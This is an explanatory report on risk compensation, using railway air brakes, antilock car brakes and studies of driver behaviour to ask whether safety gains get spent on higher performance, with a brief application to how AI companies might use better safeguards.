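# How safety technology has enabled higher performance, from brakes to flight instruments, and what this suggests for AI

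## What does it mean for a safety device to raise performance?

A safety device makes accidents less likely or less harmful. Many safety devices also change what their users can do. A train with strong brakes can run faster than one with weak brakes. A pilot who can read height and heading from instruments can fly without seeing the ground, and reactor operators who can measure a core's heat precisely can run it closer to the point where the fuel would fail. People can then carry on as before and have fewer accidents, or they can raise the operating level, meaning how fast, far, hard or widely they run the technology. Researchers have argued since at least the 1930s about which option people tend to choose and whether anyone ends up safer.

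The economist Joseph Schumpeter (1943) wrote in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* that "motorcars are traveling faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes". He was defending firms that keep prices high or hold back output, which most economists condemned. In his view, these practices did not differ fundamentally from patents, temporary trade secrets and long contracts, which most economists accepted as normal ways for a firm to protect an investment. He argued that investing in a fast-changing industry is risky, and that a firm that can shield itself from some of the risk will invest in projects it would otherwise avoid. He used brakes only as a comparison and thought the point about cars too obvious to need evidence. He also made no claim about crashes, and his sentence would be true whether the faster cars crashed more or less often than before.

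The sociologist Charles Perrow disliked the same behaviour. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and too fast for anyone to step in. In a passage on flying, quoted in Goodreads' *Normal Accidents Quotes*, he complained that technological fixes had often only enabled airlines, private pilots and the military "to run greater risks in search of increased performance". He had a similar complaint about trucks, which Wallace and Briggle summarise in the encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents*. New braking systems made brake failure on mountain roads less likely, but the number of accidents did not fall, because drivers who trusted their brakes drove faster to save time and money. The entry gives no accident counts, so the example is better evidence of the drivers' motive than of the size of the effect.

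### The stopping-distance example

Suppose a driver in fog can see 100 metres ahead and wants always to be able to stop within the distance she can see. A car that brakes at a steady deceleration *a* from a speed *v* covers a distance of v²/2a before it stops. Setting that equal to the sight distance *D* gives the highest speed at which she can still stop in time:

v = √(2aD)

If a car must be able to stop within 100 metres, brakes that slow it by 3 metres per second every second (3 m/s²) allow a safe speed of √(2 × 3 × 100), or 24.5 metres per second, which is 88 km/h. Brakes twice as strong, at 6 m/s², allow 125 km/h. The safe speed rises with the square root of the braking force, so doubling the force raises the speed by 41%.

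Real drivers need time to react. If the driver takes one second to reach the pedal, the two speeds drop to about 78 and 105 km/h, and the gain shrinks to about 34%, because better brakes don't shorten the distance the car covers before she presses them.

The faster car is more dangerous when its brakes fail. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a 1,500 kg car carries 900 kilojoules at 125 km/h, twice as much as at 88 km/h. If the brakes fail completely, all of that energy goes into the crash. If they fail only partly, for example on a wet road where the strong brakes manage just 3 m/s², the same as the old ones, the driver who set off at 125 km/h reaches the obstacle still doing 88 km/h. A driver with the old brakes, travelling at 88 km/h, would have stopped just short of it. An operator who has chosen a level of performance that depends on a device also needs to know that the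 device is working. Perrow remarked that most warning systems don't signal when they have failed.

### What people do with a safety gain

The safety margin is the gap between the level at which someone runs a system and the level at which they expect it to fail. For the driver in the fog, it is the stretch of clear road left over once she has stopped. She can divide the benefit of her new brakes between margin and speed however she likes (leaving reaction time out again):

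| Brakes | Speed | Stopping distance | Road to spare | Energy, compared with the old car at 88 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 88 km/h | 100 m | none | 1 |
| 6 m/s² | 88 km/h | 50 m | 50 m | 1 |
| 6 m/s² | 100 km/h | 64 m | 36 m | 1.3 |
| 6 m/s² | 125 km/h | 100 m | none | 2 |

If she stays at 88 km/h, she takes the whole gain as safety and has fewer accidents. If she goes up to 125 km/h, she takes it all as speed and can expect to misjudge a stop about as often as before. The number of accidents may stay the same while the harm rises, because each crash happens at a higher speed. At 100 km/h, she gains some of both.

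A safety gain can also make a new activity possible. Brakes that can slow a truck at 1 m/s² on the flat cannot stop it on a 12% downhill grade, where gravity pulls it forward at about 1.2 m/s², so no speed is safe there. With brakes that can manage 3 m/s² on the flat, a haulage company can open a route over a pass that steep. Nobody can compare accidents on the new route before and after the better brakes, because no trucks used it before. Every crash there adds to the total, unless the route replaces a more dangerous one.

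Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer. The idea is older than the term. Leonard Evans's chapter on drivers' reactions, Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), reproduces a claim from the late 1930s that better brakes will not in themselves make driving any safer. On this account, a driver keeps a constant ratio between the clear road ahead and the distance she needs to stop. When the brakes improve, she soon learns the new stopping distance and "allows only the same relative margin between field and zone as before". By the formula, a driver who likes to see twice as far as she needs to stop will do 62 km/h in the fog with the weak brakes and 88 km/h with the strong ones, stopping with 50 metres to spare in both cases.

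The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a general theory of this kind of behaviour, called risk homeostasis. He held that people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay near it, much as a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature. On this theory, a safety device lowers the risk for a while, but people notice and their behaviour brings it back up. The theory implies that over time people give back nearly all of the safety gain, which is a far stronger claim than risk compensation, which requires only that they give back some of it.

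### The offset

To tell these two claims apart, researchers need to measure the offset, which is the share of the expected safety gain lost to changed behaviour. Suppose a type of car has 1,000 accidents a year, and engineers expect a new device to cut them by 40%, to 600. If there are 900 accidents in the first year with the device, then 300 of the 400 it should have prevented happened anyway, so the offset is 75%.

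Evans expressed the same arithmetic as a formula. The actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the change that engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour, where *f* represents the users' reaction. In the example, 10% equals (1 + f) times 40%, so *f* is −0.75. The offset is *f* with its sign reversed, or 75%. If accidents had stayed at 1,000, the offset would have been 100%, and if they had risen to 1,100, it would have been 125%, meaning that the device had made things worse. The offset can also be negative. If the device reminded people of danger and made them more careful, accidents might drop to 500, and the offset would be −25%.

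The weak point of the calculation is the expected gain, which is how much accidents would fall if drivers got better brakes and drove as before. Nobody can observe this directly, so engineers have to estimate it from test tracks or old crash records. If the engineers in the example were too optimistic, and the device would really have cut accidents by 20% with driving unchanged, then the same 900 accidents imply an offset of 50%.

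Evans had a related objection to the term "risk compensation". He argued that it names a cause when the researcher has observed only a smaller benefit than expected, and that it leaves out cases where people become more careful or where harm increases. He preferred the neutral term "human behavior feedback". His warning about evidence seems right. A disappointing accident count shows that the forecast was wrong, but showing that people took more risk requires measuring what they did, such as how fast they drove.

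The most sensible early answer to whether the offset should be 100% is Smeed's from 1949, which Evans quotes. Smeed expected drivers to nearly always use up part of an improvement such as a better road, but saw no reason why they should use up exactly all of it. Some measures would lead to more accidents and others to fewer, and people should pick the ones that led to fewer. Risk homeostasis is also hard to confirm because, as Evans pointed out, no study can prove that a measure had no effect, only that the effect was smaller than some amount. A study may find an offset close to 100%, with a range of uncertainty around it, but it cannot establish that people restored their old level of risk exactly.

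People can respond only to what they notice. Evans thought drivers would hardly react to reinforcing beams inside car doors, because most of them don't know the beams are there. He thought it almost impossible for anything as visible as a seat belt or a helmet to leave behaviour entirely unchanged. Brakes are about as noticeable as a device can be, since the driver feels them every time she slows down.

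### Whose risk, and how much of it

An offset measured per kilometre can hide a rise in the number of people hurt. Risk per unit is the number of accidents per kilometre, flight hour or use, and total harm is that risk multiplied by the amount of activity. Suppose there are 100 accidents a year and a device cuts the risk per kilometre by 25%. If people drive as much as before, 75 accidents remain. If safer cars persuade them to drive 50% more, the total is 100 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 113, even though each kilometre is safer. With a 25% cut in risk, total accidents exceed the original number once driving grows by more than a third.

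This is not necessarily bad, because people value the extra driving and may think it worth the added crashes. But the harm is often external, meaning that it falls on people other than the operator who chose the operating level. The driver who speeds up from 88 to 125 km/h in fog saves time, while a pedestrian gains nothing and faces a car with twice the kinetic energy.

According to Ohio University's *Book Review* of his book, Perrow sorted accident victims into four groups: operators and other workers on the site; passengers and other users; bystanders; and fetuses and future generations, whom toxic chemicals or radiation can harm although they get no benefit from the activity. The last two groups most clearly suffer external harm. Some workers do too, because they may believe, as Perrow noted, that they cannot both follow every safety rule and produce enough to keep their jobs. In that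 case, whoever set the production target chose the operating level. Even if Wilde was right that people hold their own risk steady, it would not follow that they hold steady the risk they impose on others.

An operating cap, a limit that an outside party sets on the operating level, can stop operators from using a safety gain to raise performance. Examples are speed limits, aviation's weather minimums (the lowest visibility and cloud height in which a pilot may try to land), and the licensed power that a nuclear reactor may not exceed. If the police enforce a limit of 90 km/h on the foggy road, the driver with the strong brakes will stop in 52 metres and keep the other 48 as margin, even if she would rather drive faster. This works only while the cap stays fixed. Better brakes give drivers and road authorities a good argument for a higher limit, and if the limit rises, the gain goes into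 speed.

### Why people who work on AI safety ask

The same choice arises with AI. Safeguards such as training, filtering, monitoring, containment and restricted access make an AI system safer to use. A company that trusts its safeguards may deploy a system, internally or to the public, with more powers or to more people than it otherwise would.

Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web tool around a model of AI competition by Robert Trager and four colleagues, imagines that researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems, though not all, act according to human values, and tell every relevant company and government. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. The group attributes this to risk compensation under competition. Each company can now build a more capable system for the same amount of risk, and each fears losing to a rival that does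 so. The group expects people who use seat belts or bicycle helmets to cancel only part of the safety benefit by taking more risks, but in the model competing companies can cancel all of it. The problem is worse when harm falls on people outside the companies and when regulation is lacking.

In the model, safety research has its full effect when companies are already pushing performance as far as they practically can. They can't use extra safety to gain more performance, so any improvement lowers the risk. Oddly, this means a small safety advance helps most when companies are careless and may be wasted when they are somewhat cautious. The group also found conditions under which an advance raises total risk, but considers them very unlikely in practice.

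All of this follows from assumptions about what companies want, and real companies may behave differently. AI is too new to have much evidence on this, so this report looks at railways, cars, aircraft and reactors. Their records go back decades and include accident counts from before and after particular devices came into use.

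## How did better brakes change the speed and length of trains?

Railways had fast trains about forty years before they had a good way of stopping them. In 1830 a locomotive ran over the British politician William Huskisson at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, and another carried him seventeen miles in twenty-five minutes, about 41 mph (66 km/h). Charles Francis Adams, a Massachusetts railroad commissioner, wrote in an 1879 book on railroad accidents that trains had "practically reached at once" their highest speed, and he expected no great change in it. He added that the brakes of 1870 were still very much those of 1830.

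### Braking by hand

The driver of an early train could do little to stop it by himself. He shut off the steam and blew one long whistle blast, which American crews knew as "down brakes". Brakemen then turned a wheel on each car to wind up a chain that pressed blocks against the car's wheels. On freight trains they rode on top and crossed from roof to roof to reach the next brake wheel. According to *Mission Stop a Train*, a history of the air brake in *Trains* magazine, a train at 30 mph would travel 440 feet while the crew wound up the slack, even if that took only ten seconds. British express trains had even fewer men on the brakes. The fireman had a handbrake on the tender, guards worked handbrakes in two or three carriages, and most of the other carriages had no brakes.

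Invention & Technology's *"St. George" Westinghouse* describes an 1871 accident in which a New York Central express came upon a wrecked freight train on a drawbridge over Wappinger Creek. The engineer whistled and the trainmen jumped to their brake wheels, but the express had hardly slowed when it hit a line of oil tank cars, and thirty people died. Inventors had already tried to give the engineer control of the brakes on the whole train. One American system of 1862 used a chain that ran under the cars, but according to the engineering society ASME, it worked on no more than five cars.

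### The air brake

George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869. A steam pump on the locomotive compressed air into a tank. When the train driver opened a valve, the air flowed through a pipe under the train, with flexible hoses between the cars, and into a cylinder on each car. The air pushed out a piston, which pressed the brake blocks against the wheels. To release the brakes, the driver let the air out. EBSCO's *Westinghouse Patents His Air Brake* describes an emergency on the first demonstration run, when a frightened team of horses threw its driver onto the track. The train stopped in time, tossing about the railway executives in the last car.

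This brake had a serious fault. It needed pressure in the pipe to work, so if the train broke in two, the air escaped and nobody could apply the brakes (Usselman, 1984, *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*).

Westinghouse's automatic brake, which followed within a few years, worked the other way round and came on when the pressure in the train pipe fell. Each car carried its own tank of compressed air, called an auxiliary reservoir, and a "triple valve" that connected the tank, the pipe and the brake cylinder. Before setting off, the driver filled the pipe, and air passed through each triple valve into the car's tank. To brake, he let some air out of the pipe, and to release the brakes he put it back, according to a description of the equipment on the Catskill Archive. Letting air out left the pressure higher in the tank than in the pipe, and the difference moved the triple valve so that air rushed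 from the tank into the cylinder. Refilling the pipe moved the valve back, which emptied the cylinder and topped up the tank.

A burst hose therefore applied the brakes, just as the driver's valve did. If a coupling snapped, air escaped from both halves of the train and both stopped. A leak also kept the brakes on while the train was standing, so the crew could discover the fault before setting off. The brakes signaled these failures themselves, which Perrow complained most warning systems don't do.

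Adams thought this mattered more than stopping power. In his chapter on British brakes, which appears as Catskill Archive's *The Battle of the Brakes*, he argued that a non-automatic brake was dangerous because it was so reliable. It worked ninety-nine times in a hundred, which gave crews a "fatal confidence" in it. Of the ten failures in every thousand uses, he expected luck to avert disaster in nine and the tenth to kill people. He predicted that one unforgettable catastrophe would put an end to such brakes. Ten years later, at Armagh in Ireland, a crew uncoupled the rear carriages of an excursion train that had stalled on a hill. The train's non-automatic vacuum brake stopped working on those carriages once they were separated from the engine, and they rolled back into the next train, killing about 80 people.

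### Newark and Abbots Ripton

In June 1875 a British Royal Commission on railway accidents held brake trials near Newark, in Nottinghamshire. Engineers tested eight types of brake, each on a locomotive and thirteen carriages, and recorded about seventy runs over six days. With hand brakes alone, trains travelling at an average of 47 mph took 1,120 yards (about a kilometre) to stop. Westinghouse's automatic brake stopped a train from 52 mph in 304 yards, while its closest rival, a hydraulic brake, needed 404 yards from the same speed.

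The Commission concluded that any train on level track should be able to stop from 50 mph within 275 yards, and that the distance at other speeds should vary roughly with the square of the speed. This requires a deceleration of about 1 m/s², which is close to what the winning brake had achieved and between four and five times what the hand brakes had.

Railway officials had not known how much distance their trains needed to stop. Their fastest expresses normally ran well above the speeds in the hand-brake tests, and they had laid out their signals for shorter stops. On the Great Northern main line, a "distant" signal stood about half a mile (880 yards) before each stop signal to warn the driver to slow down. Tests in 1876 showed that an express with hand brakes could take 800 to 1,150 yards to stop from 40 to 45 mph. A driver who began braking at the distant signal might therefore pass the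 stop signal by more than 200 yards, although the railway believed it had a safety margin.

The railway ran those tests because of a crash at Abbots Ripton on 21 January 1876. During a blizzard, snow and ice held signal arms at "clear", and an express from Scotland ran at full speed into a coal train that was backing into a siding. A few minutes later an express for Leeds approached on the other track. Its driver ran over warning detonators, shut off steam and put the engine into reverse, and his fireman applied the tender brake, but the train still hit the wreckage. Thirteen people died, most of them probably in this second collision. When engineers repeated the stop with a similar train, it stopped from 45 mph in 410 to 451 yards with brakes on every carriage, compared with 795 to 1,125 yards with guards' brakes.

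Better brakes could not have prevented the first collision, because the driver of the Scottish express saw only clear signals, but they might well have prevented the second. The official inquiry criticised the lack of such brakes on the Leeds train, and criticised the company for running fast trains at full speed through the storm. Signalling that normally kept trains apart had encouraged the railway to keep up its speed even when drivers could not see far enough to protect themselves.

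The railway companies had resisted continuous brakes, which act along the whole train, as unnecessary, unreliable, expensive and dangerous. They argued that drivers who learned they could stop quickly would run faster or brake later, and would then be worse off than before if the brakes failed. Psychologists wrote about this theory, known as risk compensation, sixty years later. The companies had an obvious interest in believing it. At the end of 1878, about a sixth of British passenger locomotives and a fifth of carriages had continuous brakes. The companies had chosen different kinds, so a carriage that passed onto another company's line often went back to hand braking.

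### The problem with fifty cars

The automatic brake had a weakness on freight trains. When the driver let air out of the brake pipe, it drained only from the front, so the drop in pressure took a long time to reach the last car. The front cars braked while the rear cars kept moving and crashed into them.

A rough calculation shows why train length matters. Suppose the couplings of a long train have a total of 6 metres of slack and the front cars slow down at 0.5 m/s². If the rear brakes come on more than five seconds after the front brakes, the rear cars close the slack and hit the cars ahead at about 2.4 m/s (9 km/h). If the delay is two seconds or less, the difference in speed never exceeds 1 m/s, and the impact has about a sixth as much energy as in the first case.

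The Master Car Builders' Association, which set standards for railroad cars that passed between companies, tested brakes on fifty-car trains at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887. The trains were half loaded and half empty, and an instrument in the last car measured the shock of each stop. According to a period account from Menrva Books, the competitors' engineers most dreaded a two-mile descent that the train entered at 20 mph. The association also tested what happened when a train broke apart. In one test, the driver misunderstood and did not keep the brakes released on the front half, and the rear half ran into it and damaged two cars.

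The 1886 trials showed that Westinghouse's brake was too slow for such trains, and by the autumn of 1887 he had a better one. According to Usselman, a wider pipe carried a shock wave to the end of the train almost as soon as the driver made an emergency stop, and the wave set off a new triple valve on each car. The valves emptied air from the pipe straight into the brake cylinders, so the pressure fell all along the train rather than only at the front. A magazine article reprinted by Tesla Universe puts the delay between the first and last of fifty cars at under two seconds. That November a newspaper article, now on ExplorePAHistory, reported that an Ohio train of 25 new freight cars had several times stopped from 20 mph within about six car lengths.

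### Why freight lines waited

By 1877 nearly every American passenger train had air brakes. In 1889, according to the government figures that Usselman cites, 92% of passenger cars had the automatic type, while fewer than 8% of the country's million or so freight cars did.

The slow valve explains part of the delay, and Usselman finds a larger reason in how companies shared freight cars. A railway's passenger cars mostly stayed on its own lines, so it benefited from equipping them, but its freight cars travelled all over the country in other companies' trains. Air brakes were of little use on a car behind others without a brake pipe, so no company gained much by acting alone. Most waited until they had set up ways to agree on technical changes. The Union Pacific, Central Pacific, Santa Fe and Northern Pacific were exceptions and adopted air brakes early. They ran through mountains, and common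 ownership made it easier for western lines to act at the same time. According to notes at Stanford University, 75 to 80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes by 1891.

Managers were also unsure what the brake was worth. When the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy sent an experimental train of 23 freight cars and three coaches west in 1884, a Nebraska newspaper quoted by History Nebraska listed the chief advantages as faster shipping and less damage to goods, and didn't mention brakemen. The economic historian Albert Fishlow later calculated that air brakes raised productivity much less than steel rails did, and suggested that railways had been rational to wait. Usselman accepts that Fishlow may be right in hindsight, but managers' letters show that they didn't know this at the time.

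Congress responded to the brakemen's deaths with the Safety Appliance Act of 1893. The Act required every interstate train to have enough power-braked cars for the engineer to control its speed without hand brakes. It also required automatic couplers, so that men no longer had to stand between cars to join them. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history for the US railway regulator, describes the Act's terms. The fine for each violation was only $100, but the Act's change to injury lawsuits probably had more effect. Courts often refused damages to injured workers on the ground that they had accepted the risks of the job, and the Act took this defence away from railways that used illegal equipment. Railways obtained extensions of the deadline to 1900. In 1903 Congress passed a second Act, which required power brakes on at least 50% of the cars in each train. The Interstate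 Commerce Commission, then the federal regulator, raised the minimum to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910.

### What railways did with the extra braking

The Newark figures give a rough ceiling on how much faster trains could run with the new brakes. A train that brakes between four and five times as hard can go about twice as fast, or about 100 mph instead of 47, and still stop in the same distance. No locomotive of the 1870s could pull an ordinary train that fast, so passenger railways could not have used all of the extra braking power to raise speeds.

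Better brakes could still save time at stations. Stopping from 50 mph takes about 100 seconds at the hand-brake rate and 22 at the Newark standard, and the train loses about 40 seconds less at each stop. The practical gain is smaller, because drivers don't brake as hard as they can for a station. The Spectator (1919) credited Westinghouse with doing perhaps more than any scientist of his time to make rail travel "safe and rapid", though better locomotives and track deserve much of the credit for the speed.

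The link between brakes and speed is easier to see on freight trains. Most British goods trains had no continuous brakes until well into the twentieth century, and on the Midland main line they usually ran at no more than 25 mph. In January 1952, a test train of 52 coal wagons with continuous brakes averaged 38 mph over 127 miles. That was about 50% faster, with no change to the track or signals, though a single trial shows what the brakes made possible rather than how fast ordinary trains ran.

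Railways used the rest of the improvement to run longer, heavier trains. In July 2023 engineers tested the brakes of a 228-car train from North Dakota to Washington state. The Federal Railroad Administration's *VLT Phase IV Report* (2024) gives its length as just over 14,000 feet and its load as about 31,300 tons. A change of pressure cannot travel along a pipe faster than sound, about 1,100 feet per second, so a signal from the front of that train would take at least 12 seconds to reach the back. Westinghouse had cut the delay to under two seconds for fifty cars, but trains have since grown so much that the delay is long again. Railways now reduce it partly by placing extra locomotives along the train, which can release air from the pipe at several points.

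### Did fewer people die?

The best death rates for trainmen come from the economic historian Mark Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, and are given per thousand workers a year. The row for other causes is the total minus braking and coupling deaths.

| | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trainmen, braking (falls from cars, overhead obstructions) | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
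| US trainmen, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| US trainmen, other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| US trainmen, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| British trainmen, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |

Deaths from braking fell by 38%. Running trains faster could hardly undo this gain, because workers no longer walked along the roofs, where they could fall. Deaths from coupling fell by 55%, because of the new couplers rather than the brakes.

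Deaths from all causes fell by only 14%, because a rise of 1.0 per thousand in deaths from other causes offset nearly half of the 2.2 per thousand fall in deaths from braking and coupling. Heavier, faster trains may account for some of that rise. But 1895 was a depression year and 1901 a boom year, and McDonald's figures show that the number of trainmen grew by a third between them, so many of the men were new to a dangerous job. We can't tell from these totals how much of the rise came from the way companies used their brakes.

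The British row is another reason for caution, because the death rate of British trainmen fell by 48% even though most of their goods trains still had hand brakes. After Armagh, Parliament gave regulators the power to order both automatic brakes on passenger trains and block signalling, which allows only one train at a time into each stretch of track. Because one law covered both, we can't separate their effects on passenger safety in the British record. The American record has the same problem with brakes and couplers.

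There is no national before-and-after comparison for American passengers, because the federal government first published accident statistics around 1889, more than a decade after passenger trains had switched to air brakes. McDonald reproduces an older trade-press count of 0.88 deaths per million train-miles in 1883 and 0.98 in 1892. Passenger trains had air brakes throughout those years and most freight trains did not, so the count is little evidence of the brakes' effect, and reporting was poor. Total harm rose with traffic. By 1907, according to the publisher's description of Aldrich's *Death Rode the Rails* (2010), railways had become the largest cause of violent death in the United States, killing nearly twelve thousand passengers, workers and others that year.

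## Did antilock brakes make drivers safer?

Antilock brakes for cars are easier to study than railway brakes, which were introduced alongside new couplers and signals. Some car makers made antilock brakes standard on a model from one year to the next, so researchers could compare the old version with the new. In Munich, a research team randomly assigned taxis with and without them. Cars with antilock brakes ran into other cars less often on wet roads, as engineers had expected, but in the early studies they had about as many total crashes as other cars. Researchers have suggested that the drivers took more risks, that they used the brakes wrongly, or that the people who bought the first such cars differed from other drivers.

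### How the system works

A braking tyre grips the road best when the wheel is still turning, but slightly slower than it would if it were rolling freely. If the driver presses the pedal too hard, the wheel locks (stops turning) and the tyre slides. On most surfaces, a sliding car takes more distance to stop. A sliding tyre also has almost no sideways grip, so if the front wheels lock, the car goes straight ahead whichever way the driver turns the steering wheel, and if the rear wheels lock, the back of the car can swing round.

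An antilock system adjusts the brake pressure for the driver. *Evaluation of In-vehicle safety devices* (Färber, Färber and Popp, 1998) describes a Bosch system with a speed sensor on each wheel, extra valves in the brake lines and a control unit. When a wheel slows so abruptly that it is about to lock, the unit lowers the pressure on that wheel's brake. Once the wheel speeds up again, the unit restores the pressure, and the cycle repeats several times a second for as long as the driver brakes hard. The driver feels the pedal pulse and, in older cars, hears a noise. The system tests itself when the engine starts and while the car is moving. If it detects a fault, it alerts the driver, and the ordinary brakes still work.

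The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ran two series of stopping tests between 1988 and 1991. *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars* (Kahane, 1994), written for the agency, reports that antilock brakes kept cars steerable and stopped them from spinning during panic braking. They shortened stops substantially on wet surfaces and slightly on dry ones, but lengthened them considerably on gravel, where a locked wheel digs in and piles up stones in front of itself. In later NHTSA tests, antilock brakes lengthened stops on loose gravel by 27.2% on average. Because braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, a driver on gravel would have to go about 11% slower with antilock brakes than without them to stop in the same space, ignoring reaction time.

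Antilock brakes shorten stops mainly on wet roads. On dry roads they mostly let drivers steer while braking hard, and they shorten stops too little for drivers to go much faster and still stop in the same distance. Kahane warned that many drivers thought the main purpose of the system was to shorten stops, and called this a "serious misconception".

A German analysis of crash records from 1986 predicted that fitting every car in the country with antilock brakes would cut crashes with injuries or heavy damage by 10 to 15%. Comparing that forecast with the actual change in crashes shows how much, if any, of the expected gain was offset.

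### Taxis in Munich

In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis in real traffic. They chose antilock brakes because the brakes had done well in tests and few cars had them yet. Following the theory, they predicted no lasting drop in accidents, because the brakes did not change how much risk drivers were willing to accept. They randomly assigned a sample of Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without the system. They collected accident records for 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

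The study's main strength is random assignment. Careful drivers were no more likely than reckless ones to get the cars with antilock brakes, so any difference in crashes between the two groups should come from the brakes or from the drivers' response to them. Taxi drivers are also on the road all day, so they have time to learn what their brakes can do.

Later writers disagree slightly about the result. The German road researcher Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, wrote that drivers with antilock brakes had "rather more" accidents than drivers with ordinary brakes over the same distance in similar conditions. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, wrote that the two groups' overall crash rates did not differ. Both could be right if the taxis with antilock brakes had a few more crashes, but not enough to rule out chance.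 On either account, the taxis did not get the forecast 10 to 15% improvement, so about 100% of the expected reduction in crashes was offset.

Evans added, however, that the two groups had different kinds of crashes, and that the crashes antilock brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. He took this to mean that the brakes had reduced harm on balance. If so, the offset in harm was below 100%, and the study supports Wilde's theory much less than the crash count alone suggests.

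Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions. Neither of these quite matches what Wilde described, because a driver who overestimates her brakes may run more risk than she would knowingly accept. The observations of driving came two to five years after the accidents, so they show how such drivers behaved but can't prove that this behaviour caused the accidents.

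### Taxis in Oslo

For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes (1997)*, a Norwegian team looked for compensation directly in traffic by filming 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport. From the video they measured each taxi's speed, lane position, lane changes and headway, which is the time between one vehicle and the next. At the airport, the drivers answered questions about their cars, themselves and their driving. The researchers expected drivers to compensate more for antilock brakes, which help to avoid a crash, than for airbags, which only make one less harmful.

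Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front at significantly shorter headways. They did not go faster, but the researchers noted that dense traffic may have prevented drivers from choosing their own speed. In simple comparisons, drivers with antilock brakes also changed lanes and wore seat belts less often, although the researchers thought the drivers' backgrounds or other features of the cars might explain these two differences.

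Following more closely can add more risk than antilock brakes remove. At 80 km/h a car covers about 22 metres a second, so a driver who follows a fifth of a second closer loses more than 4 metres of headway. Antilock brakes may make up for that on a wet road, but they barely shorten the stop on a dry one, so there she has probably reduced her safety margin. The Oslo team had no control over who drove which taxi, so its evidence on cause is weaker than Munich's, but it observed a specific driver behaviour that the accident records could not reveal.

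### What happened to crashes

The largest early body of evidence on private cars is American. Kahane compared cars from the first two model years with standard antilock brakes to the same models from the last two years without them. He used police reports from Florida, Pennsylvania and Missouri for 1990 to 1992 and national records of fatal crashes for 1989 to 1993. Evans, who worked for General Motors, used crash data from five states to study seven of the company's models that had no antilock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992.

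| Type of crash | Kahane, nonfatal | Kahane, fatal | Evans, all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet roads (Kahane: crashes between vehicles) | −14% | −24% | −10% |
| Hitting pedestrians (Kahane: also cyclists) | not given | −27% | −22% |
| Running off the road | +19% | +28% | not given |
| Rollovers (Kahane: also sideways impacts with fixed objects) | +28% | +40% | +39% |

Evans's figures are relative, and his method shows why. In Texas the cars with antilock brakes had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry ones. The older versions had 1,219 and 4,865. He divided one ratio by the other:

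(579 ÷ 3,118) ÷ (1,219 ÷ 4,865) = 0.74

Taken alone, the ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer wet-road crashes. But newer cars differ from older ones in ways unrelated to brakes, and most of the 1992 cars came into use partway through the year, when the weather might have been different. Evans therefore did the same calculation for all other makes of the two model years and got 0.90. Dividing 0.74 by 0.90 gives 0.82, an 18% reduction in Texas. The reduction for all five states was 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The ratio would also fall if antilock brakes increased crashes on dry roads, but Kahane found that they made little difference to dry-road crashes between vehicles.

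The drop in wet-road collisions fits the stopping tests. Evans found that on wet roads a car with antilock brakes was 32% less likely to run into the car in front, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. When a car can stop in a shorter distance than the one behind, the risk of a rear collision rises. This risk should have fallen as more cars got antilock brakes.

The unexpected rise in cars running off the road was about as large on dry roads as on wet ones. It cancelled the gains in other types of crash, and Kahane estimated that the net effect was close to zero for all police-reported crashes and for fatal ones. He was cautious about both the rise and the gains because they were much larger than the effects usually found in evaluations of crash-avoidance devices.

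Insurance records showed similar results. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body that US insurers fund, found no change in how often cars with antilock brakes crashed or in how much the crashes cost. Evans also cites a Canadian analysis in which claims became 9% less frequent but the average claim rose by 10%, so insurers paid out about as much as before (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1).

### Did private drivers take more risk?

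Some evidence suggests that people drive harder when they know what antilock brakes do. In an experiment on a closed course, one group was told the benefits of antilock brakes and practised in a car that had them. These drivers drove faster, accelerated faster, braked later and pressed the brake pedal harder than a group with ordinary brakes and no explanation. But a closed course has no oncoming traffic or police, and the explanation may have encouraged people to try the brakes out.

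In a study for NHTSA, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, tested on public roads whether drivers with antilock brakes go faster. They recorded the speeds and number plates of cars on four Ohio highways with a laser speed gun and a video camera, in daylight and on wet and dry pavement, then used the plates to look up which cars had antilock brakes. Drivers with antilock brakes did not go significantly faster. Their average speed was slightly higher at all four sites, which would happen by chance about one time in sixteen if the brakes made no difference. Newer cars also went faster and were more likely to have antilock brakes, which may account for some of the gap. The researchers concluded that drivers were not adapting to antilock brakes in real traffic, but speeds on four highways are not enough to support that, because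 a driver could take a bend faster or brake later without changing her cruising speed.

A second study covers part of this gap. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent ordinary drivers instrumented cars for one month with antilock brakes and one month without. The instruments recorded speed, acceleration, steering, headway, lane changes and passing, and none of these differed significantly between the two months. The recordings did show the expected differences between younger and older drivers, so the equipment was sensitive enough to detect some differences in driving. One month may be too short for people to learn what their brakes can do, and these drivers knew that researchers were studying them.

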